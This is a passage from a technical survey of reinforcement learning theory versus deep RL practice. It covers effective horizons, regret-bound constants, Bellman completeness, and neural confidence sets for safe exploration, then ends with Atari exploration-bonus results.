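Real games often have an effective horizon much shorter than their full length. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, while the worst-case bound allows for about $10^{25}$ steps of learning. The effective horizon also depends on the reward and the agent's exploration policy, so it can reflect the benefit of more frequent rewards or of starting from a pre-trained policy. Three of the four older bounds do not depend on the reward.

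One reason for caution about these results is that Laidlaw and colleagues found the pattern in the same 155 problems on which they tested the measure. Another is that calculating the measure requires the complete table, so researchers can use it to explain why an agent learned Freeway but not to forecast whether a new, large system will learn.

### SQIRL and the step to neural networks

GORP memorises a sequence of actions, which fails if the same action can have different results. A follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), replaces GORP's averages with a neural network. Its algorithm, SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning), collects episodes by acting randomly from the step it is learning. It trains a network to predict the rewards that follow, improves the predictions with a few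 steps of lookahead, fixes the best action for that step and moves to the next. The proof requires the network to predict well only on situations like those in its training data, which networks often do.

The team added randomness to the BRIDGE problems by introducing a 25% chance that the previous action repeats. SQIRL solved 89% of the problems that both PPO and DQN solved, and 2% of those that neither solved. It solved 77 problems in total, while PPO solved 98 and DQN solved 78. Its learning times had a rank correlation of 0.80 with PPO's, higher than the 0.55 between PPO's and DQN's.

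This is good evidence that the deep algorithms succeed for reasons similar to SQIRL's, but weaker evidence that SQIRL is a good learner, because the team tuned SQIRL's lookahead and sample size separately for each problem.

SQIRL's bound is also much less accurate than the comparison might suggest. For a network with $n$ parameters and $\ell$ layers, it grows in proportion to

$$\frac{k\,5^k H^3\, n\,\ell\, A^{\bar H_k}}{\epsilon}$$

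where $\epsilon$ is the permitted loss of reward and $\bar H_k$ is a version of the effective horizon for random problems. With a million parameters, three layers, two actions and 100 steps per episode, this exceeds 10 trillion even with the hidden constants set to one. The experiments stopped at 5 million steps. So the theory identifies a property that makes problems easy, but its number for a network is not a usable estimate of training time.

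### Constants

Part of the gap comes from constants that theorists usually drop. Drago, Mussi and Metelli argue in *Position: Constants are Critical in Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that dropping them leads to algorithms that explore far more than they need to. Their test case is UCBVI, an optimistic tabular algorithm from *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). UCBVI estimates transitions from visit counts, adds an exploration bonus to each action's value, and acts greedily on the result.

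Drago and colleagues reworked the proof to justify a smaller bonus. The main term of the bonus shrank by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and the main term of the regret bound by a factor of 1.25. In experiments, the measured regret fell by a factor of 1.87 on average. The test problems were tiny, mostly randomly generated with three states and three actions. Another was a five-state version of RiverSwim, a standard exploration test in which an agent has to keep swimming against a current.

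A newer algorithm, MVP, did much worse, although its guarantee is stronger. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that UCBVI reaches the best possible rate of regret only after a very long initial phase, while MVP does so for any number of episodes. But the constant in the main term of MVP's bonus is about 51, compared with 2 in the improved UCBVI, although the logarithms also differ. MVP also discards data as it learns. On RiverSwim, its regret was still growing linearly after 100,000 episodes.

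Even the improved bound is useless for predicting performance at this scale. With a failure probability of 0.05, it allows a regret of about 4.4 billion on the RiverSwim run. The run has 100,000 episodes of ten steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step, so even an agent that received no reward would have a regret of at most 1 million.

Logarithmic factors can matter too. *Closing the Log Gap* (2026) argues that the extra logarithm in the regret of UCBVI's variants arises partly because their oversized bonus makes the agent explore too much, not only because the proofs are loose. Drago and colleagues conjecture that constants matter even more in deep reinforcement learning, but did not test this.

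### The completeness assumption

Better constants would not help if the theorem's assumptions failed. Many proofs for value-based methods like DQN assume something called Bellman completeness. These methods train a function $f$ to match a target built from its own estimates of the next state. The target is the Bellman backup:

$$(\mathcal{T}f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} f(s',a')\right]$$

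A network's function class is the set of all functions it can compute with different weights. The class is realisable if it contains the true optimal Q-values. It is Bellman complete if it contains the backup $\mathcal{T}f$ of every function $f$ in the class.

Completeness stops errors from building up. If the network can't represent a target exactly, its approximation error enters the target for the step before. This error is hard to detect because the training loss mixes it with the randomness of the next state. Separating the two requires a second, independent sample from the same state and action, which an agent in a large environment rarely gets.

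In a linear MDP, every backup is linear in the features, so the class of linear functions is complete. Nothing ensures the same for a network. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, an essay on this open problem, points out that adding a function to a class can destroy completeness. Suppose there is no reward at step 1 and the only candidate value at both steps is 0.6. This class is complete. If we add 0.7 as a candidate at step 2 only, its backup is 0.7, which is missing at step 1. A bigger network is more likely to contain the right answer, but it also contains more functions whose backups it has to represent. The essay calls this "seriously at odds with RL practice", since nobody expects an algorithm to break when the network gets slightly larger.

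It is not known whether online learning needs completeness. For learning from a fixed dataset, researchers have proved that good data and realisability are not enough in general. But if the agent can return to states it has already seen and try again, an efficient algorithm exists that doesn't need completeness. Simulators usually allow this, unlike most physical robots. SQIRL's proof doesn't need completeness either, but without it the bound gets worse by a factor that grows with the number of lookahead steps, which is tolerable when that number is small.

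Some theory covers neural networks directly, but the early results were impractical. Liu, Viano and Cevher (2022), in *Understanding Deep Neural Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning via ϵ-Greedy Exploration*, cite an analysis that treats very wide networks as nearly linear and needs a width of order $K^{13}$ for $K$ episodes. Ignoring constants, that is $10^{39}$ neurons for a thousand episodes. Their own result for two-layer networks needs a width of order only $\sqrt{K}$, or about 32, but it assumes that the true Q-values suit such a network, that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, and that the training samples are independent.

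### What defenders of the theory can say

Worst-case bounds cover every problem of a given size, including ones that nobody will encounter, so most real problems should be easier. The bounds were never meant as forecasts. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm like MVP can be valuable for the proof techniques it introduces, even if nobody should run it.

Instance-dependent theory, which uses properties of the particular problem such as its effective horizon, predicts success better. Simchowitz and Jamieson, in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, prove that optimistic algorithms' regret grows only logarithmically when the best action in each state is clearly better than the others. Dann, Marinov and colleagues, in *Beyond Value-Function Gaps*, show that an agent can achieve low regret without learning how to behave in states that an optimal policy never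 reaches, which removes some of the looseness in bounds that count every state.

Lower bounds are useful in a different way, because they apply to every algorithm, including deep ones with networks of any size. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs at least $H(\lceil A^H/2\rceil - 1)$ steps to solve some deterministic problem with $A$ actions and a horizon of $H$ steps. With two actions and a horizon of 50, that is about $2.8 \times 10^{16}$ steps. If a deep agent learns a 50-step task quickly, either the task has helpful structure or the agent started with relevant knowledge.

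### Tests since 2025

Later work gives the effective horizon some support but also shows what it leaves out. Karwowski and Douglas compared it with incoherence, their measure of how far a policy fails to account for its own future choices. Across 140 small random problems, the two had a correlation of 0.244. Incoherence correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.395, with how often the action with the highest expected return under random play was the wrong one. Both correlations are weak, and the study did not train any deep reinforcement learning agents.

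A more basic limitation is that a problem's difficulty depends on how the agent observes it. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) gave agents the same underlying problem either as a short list of numbers or as an image, and the difficulty changed greatly. Measures calculated from the table were poor predictors on their own, although an earlier study, *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022), had found a clear relation between two such measures and the performance of four non-tabular agents. The effective horizon must have the same limitation, because it is also calculated from the table and so has the same value for both versions.

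*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for language models solving mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward, it is optimal to choose the token with the highest Q-value under a uniformly random policy. Each token leads to a new branch of possible texts, so any token that can lead to a correct answer is a good choice. The paper's algorithm, ROVER, solved 8.2 percentage points more competition problems on the first attempt than standard methods did.

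However, this property alone does not make the effective horizon short. If a correct answer requires 20 specific tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, choosing tokens at random finds it once in $10^{100}$ attempts, as in the route that gives a reward only at the end. ROVER works in practice because it starts from a pre-trained model. If that model answers correctly one time in ten, a few dozen samples will usually include several successes. The effective horizon therefore has to be measured from the pre-trained model's behaviour, and nobody can calculate it from a table of all possible texts.

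### Reward is not safety

All these studies measured reward or the time needed to earn it, not constraint violation, so they don't show whether a bound on violation predicts how often a deep agent exceeds its cost budget. Researchers could test this by adding costs to the BRIDGE tables, calculating the safety bounds exactly, and comparing them with the violations of trained agents.

When the effective horizon is short, an agent can learn from random actions which choices earn reward. Learning can still be unsafe, because in a real environment someone has to bear the consequences of those actions. In the mountain race, for example, a runner who takes the ridge and then chooses at random falls into the chasm half the time.

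The defence that worst cases are rare is also weaker for safety. A forecast that is right 86% of the time could help a team decide where to use its compute, but a safety guarantee that is wrong for one problem in seven is unacceptable. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that standard high-probability guarantees cover only one failure probability, chosen in advance, whereas safety-critical uses require knowing how likely losses of every size are.

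Smaller constants would also help safe algorithms by shortening the long baseline phase, but the risk of making them too small is different. An exploration bonus that is too small may leave an agent stuck with a mediocre policy. If an engineer shrinks the safety margin on cost below what the proof supports, the agent can deploy a policy that it calculates to be safe but that exceeds the budget.

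## Can a neural network supply a valid confidence set?

The zero-violation proofs for tables and linear MDPs depend on a confidence set that contains the truth. In a table, visit counts provide this set, and researchers have proposed several substitutes for neural networks. They can prove less about a substitute the more closely it resembles an ordinary trained network.

A valid confidence set has to hold everywhere the agent might plan to go. Many methods need only a useful ranking, in which larger stated uncertainty tends to go with larger error. Suppose a robot underestimates the collision cost of three aisles by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and its stated uncertainties are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. These uncertainties rank the errors perfectly and could guide the robot to the aisle it most needs to study. But each error is ten times the stated uncertainty, so a robot that used the uncertainties to check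 its cost budget could exceed the budget in any of the three aisles.

### Elliptical bonuses

With linear features, the elliptical bonus takes the place of the count. Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021), in *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, apply it to a robot whose sensors describe each nearby state $s$ by a feature vector $\phi$. The robot must keep a safety value $g(s)$ above a threshold at every step. They assume that $g(s) = \mu(\phi^{\top}\theta)$, where the weights $\theta$ are unknown and $\mu$ is a known increasing function, such as the identity or a logistic curve. With fitted weights $\tilde\theta$, the confidence interval is

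$$\left|g(s) - \mu(\phi^{\top}\tilde\theta)\right| \le \beta\sqrt{\phi^{\top}W^{-1}\phi}, \qquad W = \sum_{i}\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}$$

The sum runs over past measurements, and $\beta$ depends on the noise and the permitted failure probability.

Let the two features measure how busy and how narrow a square is. The robot has 100 measurements from busy, wide squares with $\phi = (1, 0)$ and 4 from quiet, narrow squares with $\phi = (0, 1)$. Then $W$ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the square root in the formula gives

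| Features | Measurements of this kind | Uncertainty before scaling by $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100 | $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.10$ |
| (0, 1) | 4 | $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.50$ |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | $\sqrt{0.36/100 + 0.64/4} \approx 0.40$ |

The robot has never encountered a square of the third kind, but the formula still gives an uncertainty for it, nearly all of which comes from the scarce data on narrow squares. If $\mu$ is the identity, the noise level is 0.1 and the failure probability is 5%, then $\beta$ is about 0.61, so the safety estimate for that square could be wrong by up to 0.25.

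As with linear MDPs, the features must be fixed and the assumed form must be exact. A curved $\mu$ also requires a minimum amount of data in every direction. With a logistic curve, true weights of length 1 and the same noise, I calculate that minimum to be about 2,700 measurements per direction, far more than the four from narrow squares.

### Gaussian processes and the norm bound

A Gaussian process uses a kernel $k(s, s')$ instead of a feature list. The kernel specifies how closely the values at two points should agree. Given the data, closed-form formulas produce a mean estimate and a standard deviation at every point. If the kernel is $\phi(s)^{\top}\phi(s')$ and the noise has variance 1, this standard deviation equals the elliptical bonus with the identity matrix added to $W$, so a Gaussian process generalises the linear case.

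The confidence interval is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, control its width with

$$\beta_t = B + \nu\sqrt{2\left(\Gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}$$

Here $\nu$ is the noise level, $\delta$ is the failure probability, and $\Gamma_{t-1}$ is the most information that the measurements so far could carry about the function. $B$ is an upper bound on the function's norm in the kernel's function space. This norm measures how sharply the function can vary.

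The engineer has to supply $B$, which can affect $\beta$ more than everything else in the formula. With $\nu = 0.1$, $\Gamma = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is about 1.5 if $B$ is 1 and 10.5 if $B$ is 10. The data can't determine $B$, because a function that looks smooth at every visited point may have a sharp peak between two of them. Wachi and Sui also assume a known limit on how fast safety changes with distance, and a set of starting states already known to be safe.

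Wachi, Wei and Sui object that such smoothness often fails to hold. For example, safety on a road changes abruptly when a pedestrian steps out. They also point out that Gaussian processes require a lot of computation and that the guarantees need many samples.

### Treating a network as a linear model

One way to bring a network under these proofs is to make it behave like a linear model. Zhou, Li and Gu (2019), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, did this for contextual bandits, single-step problems in which the agent sees a description of each option and picks one. Their algorithm, NeuralUCB, uses the network's gradient as the feature vector. The gradient $g(x;\theta)$ lists how much the output for input $x$ would change with each weight in $\theta$. For a network with $m$ neurons per layer, the bonus is

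$$\gamma\sqrt{g(x;\theta)^{\top}Z^{-1}g(x;\theta)/m}$$

where $Z$ accumulates past gradients as $W$ accumulates past features.

The argument relies on the weights of an extremely wide network moving so little in training that the output is almost linear in them. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is therefore almost constant, and the network behaves like a Gaussian process with the neural tangent kernel.

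The required width grows in proportion to $T^4K^4L^6$ for $T$ rounds, $K$ options and $L$ layers. For 1,000 rounds, four options and three layers, that is about $2 \times 10^{17}$ neurons per layer with constants and logarithms set to one. At a more ordinary width of 1,000, one factor in the formula for $\gamma$ reaches about 460 by the last round, although the rewards lie between 0 and 1. The formula also contains a norm bound on the unknown reward function, which again raises the problem of choosing $B$. $Z$ has a row and a column for every weight, so for a network with a million weights it has a trillion entries. *Learning Neural Contextual Bandits Through Perturbed Rewards* (2022) calls the amount of added computation "prohibitively high". Later work such as *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) extended the confidence bounds to smoother kinds of neuron,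 but the bounds still apply to networks with far more weights than data.

Even with better constants, the proof would still need the network's features to stay close to their random initialisation, whereas much of a network's advantage comes from learning new features. Zhou and colleagues themselves expected a variant with frozen gradients to perform worse in practice than the one that keeps training.

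Another approach needs less computation because it applies the elliptical bonus only to the network's last layer and treats the layers below as a feature map. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2020) proved a regret bound for this approach, again for a sufficiently wide network. Its confidence bound has an extra term for the bias that the learned features introduce.

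In the warehouse example, feature drift can make the agent more certain about unknown squares than familiar ones. Suppose further training changes the features of the busy, wide squares from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) and gives (1, 0) to a kind of square that the robot has never entered. If the agent keeps the old matrix, the familiar squares' uncertainty rises from 0.10 to 0.40, and the unknown squares get 0.10. The agent can repair this by recomputing the matrix from stored images, but it can't repair a network that gives a dangerous new square the same features as a safe familiar one. The bonus on the dangerous square is then small, and every further visit to the safe square shrinks that bonus.

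### Ensembles

Most deep reinforcement learning researchers settle for ensembles. They train several networks from different random starting weights and use the networks' disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) gives the usual informal reason, which is that networks with different starting weights tend to reach different solutions, and these differ more on unfamiliar inputs. This method provides no $\beta$ that converts disagreement into an interval with a stated probability. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds an explicit set of plausible values from an ensemble, but such a set still needs an argument that it contains the true value.

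An ensemble's members can agree closely on a wrong prediction. For any quantity they predict, their average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance among them, and their disagreement measures only the variance. If five networks predict 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.06 collisions when the true figure is 0.30, the error of their mean is about 40 times their standard deviation. Such errors are most likely far from the data, because the members have the same architecture and the same gaps in their training data, and may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

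Training choices can make ensemble members even more alike. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) examined ensembles of Q-networks that learn from a fixed dataset. Many algorithms combined the members' estimates into one pessimistic training target, the mean minus the standard deviation, and trained every member on it. The paper proposed computing each member's target from only that member's own estimate and applying the pessimism after training.

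The order matters because a network's generalisation can give one state's value a negative weight in another's. Suppose the uncertainties at two states are 0.1 and 1, and the second enters the first with weight −0.5. With a shared target, the penalty is $0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4$, which raises the estimate. With independent targets, the penalty is the standard deviation of the combined value, which can't be negative and is about 0.51 if the two errors are unrelated. In 221 of 1,000 simulations with linear models and random data, the shared penalty raised at least one estimate.

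The difference was large in practice. In the antmaze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze after learning from recordings of other journeys. On the two hardest mazes, 64 independent networks scored 72.6 and 71.4, while the best earlier method scored 39.6 and 47.5. Shared targets failed completely, though only two lines of code were different. Ensembles that need less computation, including ones whose members share all but the last layer, failed for most settings.

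These results show that independence improves the uncertainty estimate, but not that the estimate is valid. The team subtracted either four or eight standard deviations, whichever scored better, and for narrow datasets such as expert demonstrations it sometimes had to add a penalty on unfamiliar actions.

### ActSafe with and without its theorem

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, present one algorithm in two versions, one with a safety proof and one for neural networks, which makes it possible to see exactly what changes between them. The agent learns a model of how its actions change the state, while the costs and rewards are known. After episode $n$, the model gives a mean prediction $\mu_n$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n$ for each state-action pair $z$. The theorem assumes that the model is well calibrated, in the sense that with probability at least $1-\delta$

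$$\left|\mu_{n,j}(z) - f^*_j(z)\right| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_{n,j}(z) \quad \text{for all } z,\ j \text{ and } n$$

where $f^*$ is the true dynamics and $j$ runs over the coordinates of the state.

The safety argument is then the same as for OptPess-LP, and so is the guarantee that, with high probability, no policy is over budget in any episode. Here a policy's pessimistic cost is its highest expected cost under any model in the set. The agent starts from policies already known to be safe and first explores where its model is most uncertain, then later pursues reward. The exploration shrinks the set, so more policies have a pessimistic cost within budget.

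As and colleagues satisfy the calibration assumption with a Gaussian process and a known norm bound. For neural networks, they suggest recalibrating the uncertainty on data, but this usually makes the intervals right only on average, whereas the definition requires them to hold at every $z$ simultaneously. The theorem also bounds how many exploratory episodes are enough for near-optimal reward. That bound grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, which is a factor of $10^{18}$ for the 1,000-step episodes in their larger experiments.

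The practical version learns from camera images. It trains an ensemble of world models, networks that predict how a compressed description of the scene will change. The set of plausible models shrinks to the ensemble's members, so for the set to be valid in the theorem's sense, the true dynamics would have to coincide with one of them. The agent also doesn't search this set for the worst case. It adds a charge for disagreement to the predicted cost at each step:

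$$c(s,a) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s,a)\|$$

An earlier result shows that a suitable $\lambda$ makes the total pessimistic, but As and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a setting to tune. Its value can determine which policies the agent may use. If the disagreement averages 0.02 per step over 1,000 steps and the budget is 25, then, ignoring discounting, a policy's predicted cost can be at most 5 with $\lambda = 1$ and at most 23 with $\lambda = 0.1$. Tuning $\lambda$ by trial also means running the agent with values that are too small.

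In the experiments closest to the theory, ActSafe used a Gaussian process to explore two simple control tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, for ten episodes each, and incurred no safety cost. A version without pessimism did incur costs, as did OPAX, an exploration algorithm with no safety mechanism. ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward. Even in these experiments, the agent approximated the worst case by taking the highest cost among sampled trajectories.

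The vision experiments used Safety-Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. Because As et al. consider it impractical to guarantee safety with a randomly initialised network and no prior knowledge, every agent had a warm-up of 200,000 steps, or 200 episodes, in which it did not have to be safe. Over the rest of the 5 million steps, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than the three algorithms it was compared with, but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. In three harder tasks with rare rewards, it exceeded the budget once.

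So although the theorem guarantees safety from the first episode, the experiments showed only fewer violations after an unsafe start. The ensemble also does not explain all of the improvement. ActSafe optimises its policy with a log barrier, a penalty that rises steeply as the predicted cost nears the budget. When the team replaced the barrier with a Lagrangian method and kept the same warm-up, the agent no longer stayed within the budget throughout training. Pessimism did help in a separate test, in which the agent trained in one simulator and then moved to another with different motors and floor friction. Agents without pessimism or the barrier did not always transfer safely.

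### Right order, wrong size

A cautious enough $\lambda$ can keep violation counts low even when the confidence set is invalid. Singh (2026) tested the uncertainty directly in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, using a published world model for a four-legged robot. The model has five members, and their disagreement serves as a penalty when a policy trains inside it.

Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, the disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, but the intervals it gave were far too narrow. If the errors followed a normal distribution with the stated spread, 68% would fall within one standard deviation. Only 4.6% did at 100 steps, and only 16% did even one step ahead, before any error had built up.

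Two design choices explain part of this. The five members share 89% of their parameters, and at every step they all receive the same averaged prediction as input. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Ensembles of separately trained networks reached 48% to 60%, still short of 68%.

A larger penalty weight can't fully correct the scale, because matching the one-step errors would take a multiplier of 6.6 and matching those at 368 steps would take 42. Singh also fitted a separate multiplier for each forecast length. For the published model, this restored coverage at one standard deviation, but coverage at two standard deviations was 84% at 100 steps instead of the expected 95%. Large errors, which matter most for safety, were more common than they would be under a normal distribution. On episodes that a model had not trained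 on, the correction worked in only 72 of 180 checks. The study covers one robot and one gait, and Singh trained no policy, so it doesn't measure how many violations the bad scale would cause.

*UNIQ* (2026), which also studies deep reinforcement learning, makes a milder version of the same point. It describes deep ensembles as well calibrated but rescales their disagreement because the scale depends on the task. It uses conformal calibration, which chooses a multiplier so that the intervals cover a set proportion of held-out examples. This coverage guarantee extends to new examples of the same kind, but a learning agent keeps changing which situations it meets, so its next examples may be of a different kind.

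### Uncertainty in language models

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how much of a language model's error an ensemble fails to reveal through disagreement among its members. It splits the model's avoidable prediction loss into a visible part, which disappears when the members pool their predictions, and an invisible part, which remains because the members share the error. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster. In Pythia, a family of openly released models, a tenfold increase in size cuts the visible part by about 37% and the invisible part by about 48%. Disagreement therefore captures a growing share of the avoidable loss in larger models. The size of that share depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text itself is.

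That is encouraging for independently trained models, but few teams can afford to pre-train a large language model five times. A shortcut is to train one model and make copies late in training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that copies made halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement that independent models would show. Extrapolating the same formula to copies made with a tenth of training left gives a loss of about 82%. LoRA ensembles, which keep the shared model fixed and train only small added matrices, showed a further two- to fourfold reduction in disagreement. Reward models fine-tuned from one pre-trained model also have less disagreement because they share their pre-training. Adding a training penalty to make ensemble members disagree more increased disagreement, but mostly by making the individual members worse.

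Calibration alone is also weaker than it sounds. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that recalibrating 45 public model checkpoints improved their next-token loss by less than 0.34%, so the probabilities were already close to calibrated. But they point out that a model that ignores context and always predicts each token's overall frequency is also perfectly calibrated. The equivalent in safety is a cost model that gives every response a 5% chance of being harmful when 5% of responses are. Reinforcement learning could then move the policy entirely onto the harmful responses without changing the predicted cost. The tabular proofs avoid this because their confidence sets hold for every policy at once.

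Good calibration on tokens does not carry over to whole answers. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes language models as systematically miscalibrated on question answering. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when agents act over many steps, calibration at each step does not imply calibration for the whole task. If an agent correctly assigns each of ten steps a 95% chance of success, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time when failures are independent, and 95% of the time when they always occur together.

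Lin and colleagues also ran four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages hid overconfidence that appeared late in the tasks.

### When a ranking is enough

Many uses of uncertainty don't need a valid confidence set. If an agent explores where its networks disagree most, their disagreement has to rank the options correctly, but tuning the weight on that disagreement can correct a constant error in its scale. A system that refers its least certain answers to a person also needs a correct ranking and can tolerate a constant error in scale. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses disagreement between different language models to find answers that one model gives confidently but wrongly.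 One of its two tests is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so multiplying every score by ten would not change the result.

A cost budget also requires someone to decide how much uncertainty is too much. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which presents a method for steering robots away from situations their world model can't predict, treats calibrating that threshold as a separate problem. It also warns that the variance of an ensemble's predictions combines model uncertainty with randomness in the environment. A robot that relies on this variance may avoid a noisy but harmless aisle and enter one where all its networks make the same error.

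Even a good ranking can deteriorate once an agent optimises against it. A rank correlation of 0.90 on recorded data still leaves some situations with low disagreement and high error. Training a policy to earn reward while avoiding disagreement can push it towards them, and the recorded data may contain few examples of the situations it reaches.

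## Does optimism help neural agents explore?

A correct ranking of uncertainties can be enough to guide exploration, but the tabular proofs of optimism require each bonus to be at least as large as the error it covers. The bonuses in deep agents don't meet this requirement, so only experiments can show whether they help.

### Why optimism bounds regret

We first consider reward without cost. An optimistic agent adds a bonus $b$ to each estimated reward and follows the policy with the highest inflated value $\bar V$. The proof that its regret stays small has three steps.

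First, the bonuses cover the estimation errors, so the best policy's inflated value is at least its true value $V^{\pi^*}$. The agent picked the policy with the highest inflated value, so that policy's inflated value is also at least $V^{\pi^*}$.

Second, the agent's loss in episode $k$ is therefore at most the amount by which it overrates its own policy:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi^k} \le \bar V^{\pi^k} - V^{\pi^k} \le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^k}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} b_k(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

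The factor of 2 is there because the estimate may already be too high before the agent adds the bonus. A large loss is possible only if the agent passes through cells with large bonuses, which are the cells it has little data on.

Third, every visit to a cell shrinks its bonus. If the bonus after $n$ visits is $1/\sqrt{n}$, the bonuses from $N$ visits add up to at most $2\sqrt{N}$. With a fixed number of cells, total regret over $K$ episodes grows like $\sqrt{K}$.

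Suppose the warehouse robot has used one aisle so often that it has an accurate estimate of the aisle's yield, 0.6 deliveries per run. It has tried another aisle four times and averaged 0.3. With a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the second aisle scores 0.8, so the robot tries it again. If the average stays at 0.3, the score drops below 0.6 after the twelfth visit and the robot returns to the first aisle, having lost an average of 0.3 deliveries per run over eight extra runs.

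A tabular agent also plans with the inflated rewards over the whole episode, so an unfamiliar room ten steps away raises the value of the first step towards it. Researchers call this deep exploration. The usual alternative, ε-greedy exploration, takes a random action with a small probability ε and would have to take all ten steps by chance.

### Imitating a visit count

Deep agents that learn from images need a replacement for visit counts. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) describes several. In each case, the agent multiplies an exploration bonus by a tuned weight and adds it to the game's own reward.

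A pseudo-count starts from a density model, which assigns each image $s$ a probability $\rho(s)$ based on the images seen so far. The model then trains on $s$ once more, and the probability rises to $\rho'(s)$. The pseudo-count and the bonus are

$$\hat N(s) = \left(\frac{\rho'(s)}{\rho(s)} - 1\right)^{-1}, \qquad b(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat N(s)}}$$

If observing a state once more raises its probability by 25%, the pseudo-count is 4 and the bonus is 0.5. If it raises the probability by 1%, the pseudo-count is 100 and the bonus is 0.1. In a table, where $\rho$ is the observed frequency, the formula nearly recovers the real count. For example, it gives 4.02 for a state seen 4 times in 1,000 steps.

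Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, which has fixed random weights, on the images the agent encounters. The exploration bonus is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs. It is small for images like those in the training data and usually larger for new ones. But its size has no guaranteed relation to the error in the agent's value estimates, so the first step of the proof no longer holds.

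The timing also differs. A tabular algorithm gives an untried action its largest bonus before the agent tries it, but an agent that adds RND to its reward gets the bonus only after it reaches a new state. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the missing property first-visit optimism and restores it by adding an ensemble's errors directly to the value estimate.

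Any bonus also changes the problem the agent is solving. In the proof, this is harmless because the bonuses shrink on schedule. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a bonus that persists can bias the final policy away from the best one.

### The same learner with different bonuses

Several papers had reported record scores on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and rare rewards. They used different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so it was hard to tell how much their exploration bonuses had contributed. Taïga and colleagues combined each bonus with the same learner, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and trained every agent for 200 million game frames. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and kept those settings for the other games.

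ε-greedy exploration did poorly on Montezuma's Revenge. The other methods consistently reached 2,500 points, and an older pseudo-count method reached 5,000, matching the more recent bonuses. But on five of the six hard exploration games, the bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy. On one of them, Gravitar, ε-greedy was clearly better than the others. So the bonuses brought no significant gain on the hard games as a group.

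Exploration bonuses could lower scores on easy games. Pseudo-counts did so on every easy game except Seaquest, while RND only matched ε-greedy. When rewards are frequent, a bonus mostly distracts the agent from scoring.

The 2020 version of the study, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, suggests that changes in architecture explain the recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge better than improved exploration does. This conclusion was fair to the bonuses as add-ons, but less fair to RND than to the others, because the study used only the RND bonus and left out other techniques from the original RND paper that mattered for its score. Some published agents had also trained for ten times as many frames as those in the study.

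### Atari since then

Later bonus-based agents improved, but not by much on the hardest games. The large gains came when researchers stopped training a policy on the bonus. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) presents a search method called GowU (Go-With-Uncertainty). It runs groups of game copies in parallel, and each copy takes mostly random actions for a few steps at a time. When a copy loses a life, the program resets it to the state of the highest-scoring surviving copy in its group, using the RND error to break ties. PPO then trains a policy from the best trajectories, starting near the end of each one and gradually moving the starting point back.

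| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| MEME (bonus-based) | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| BYOL-Hindsight (bonus-based) | about 14,500 | about 16,200 | about 2,300 |
| Go-Explore (search with resets) | 43,791 | 6,945 | 2,281 |
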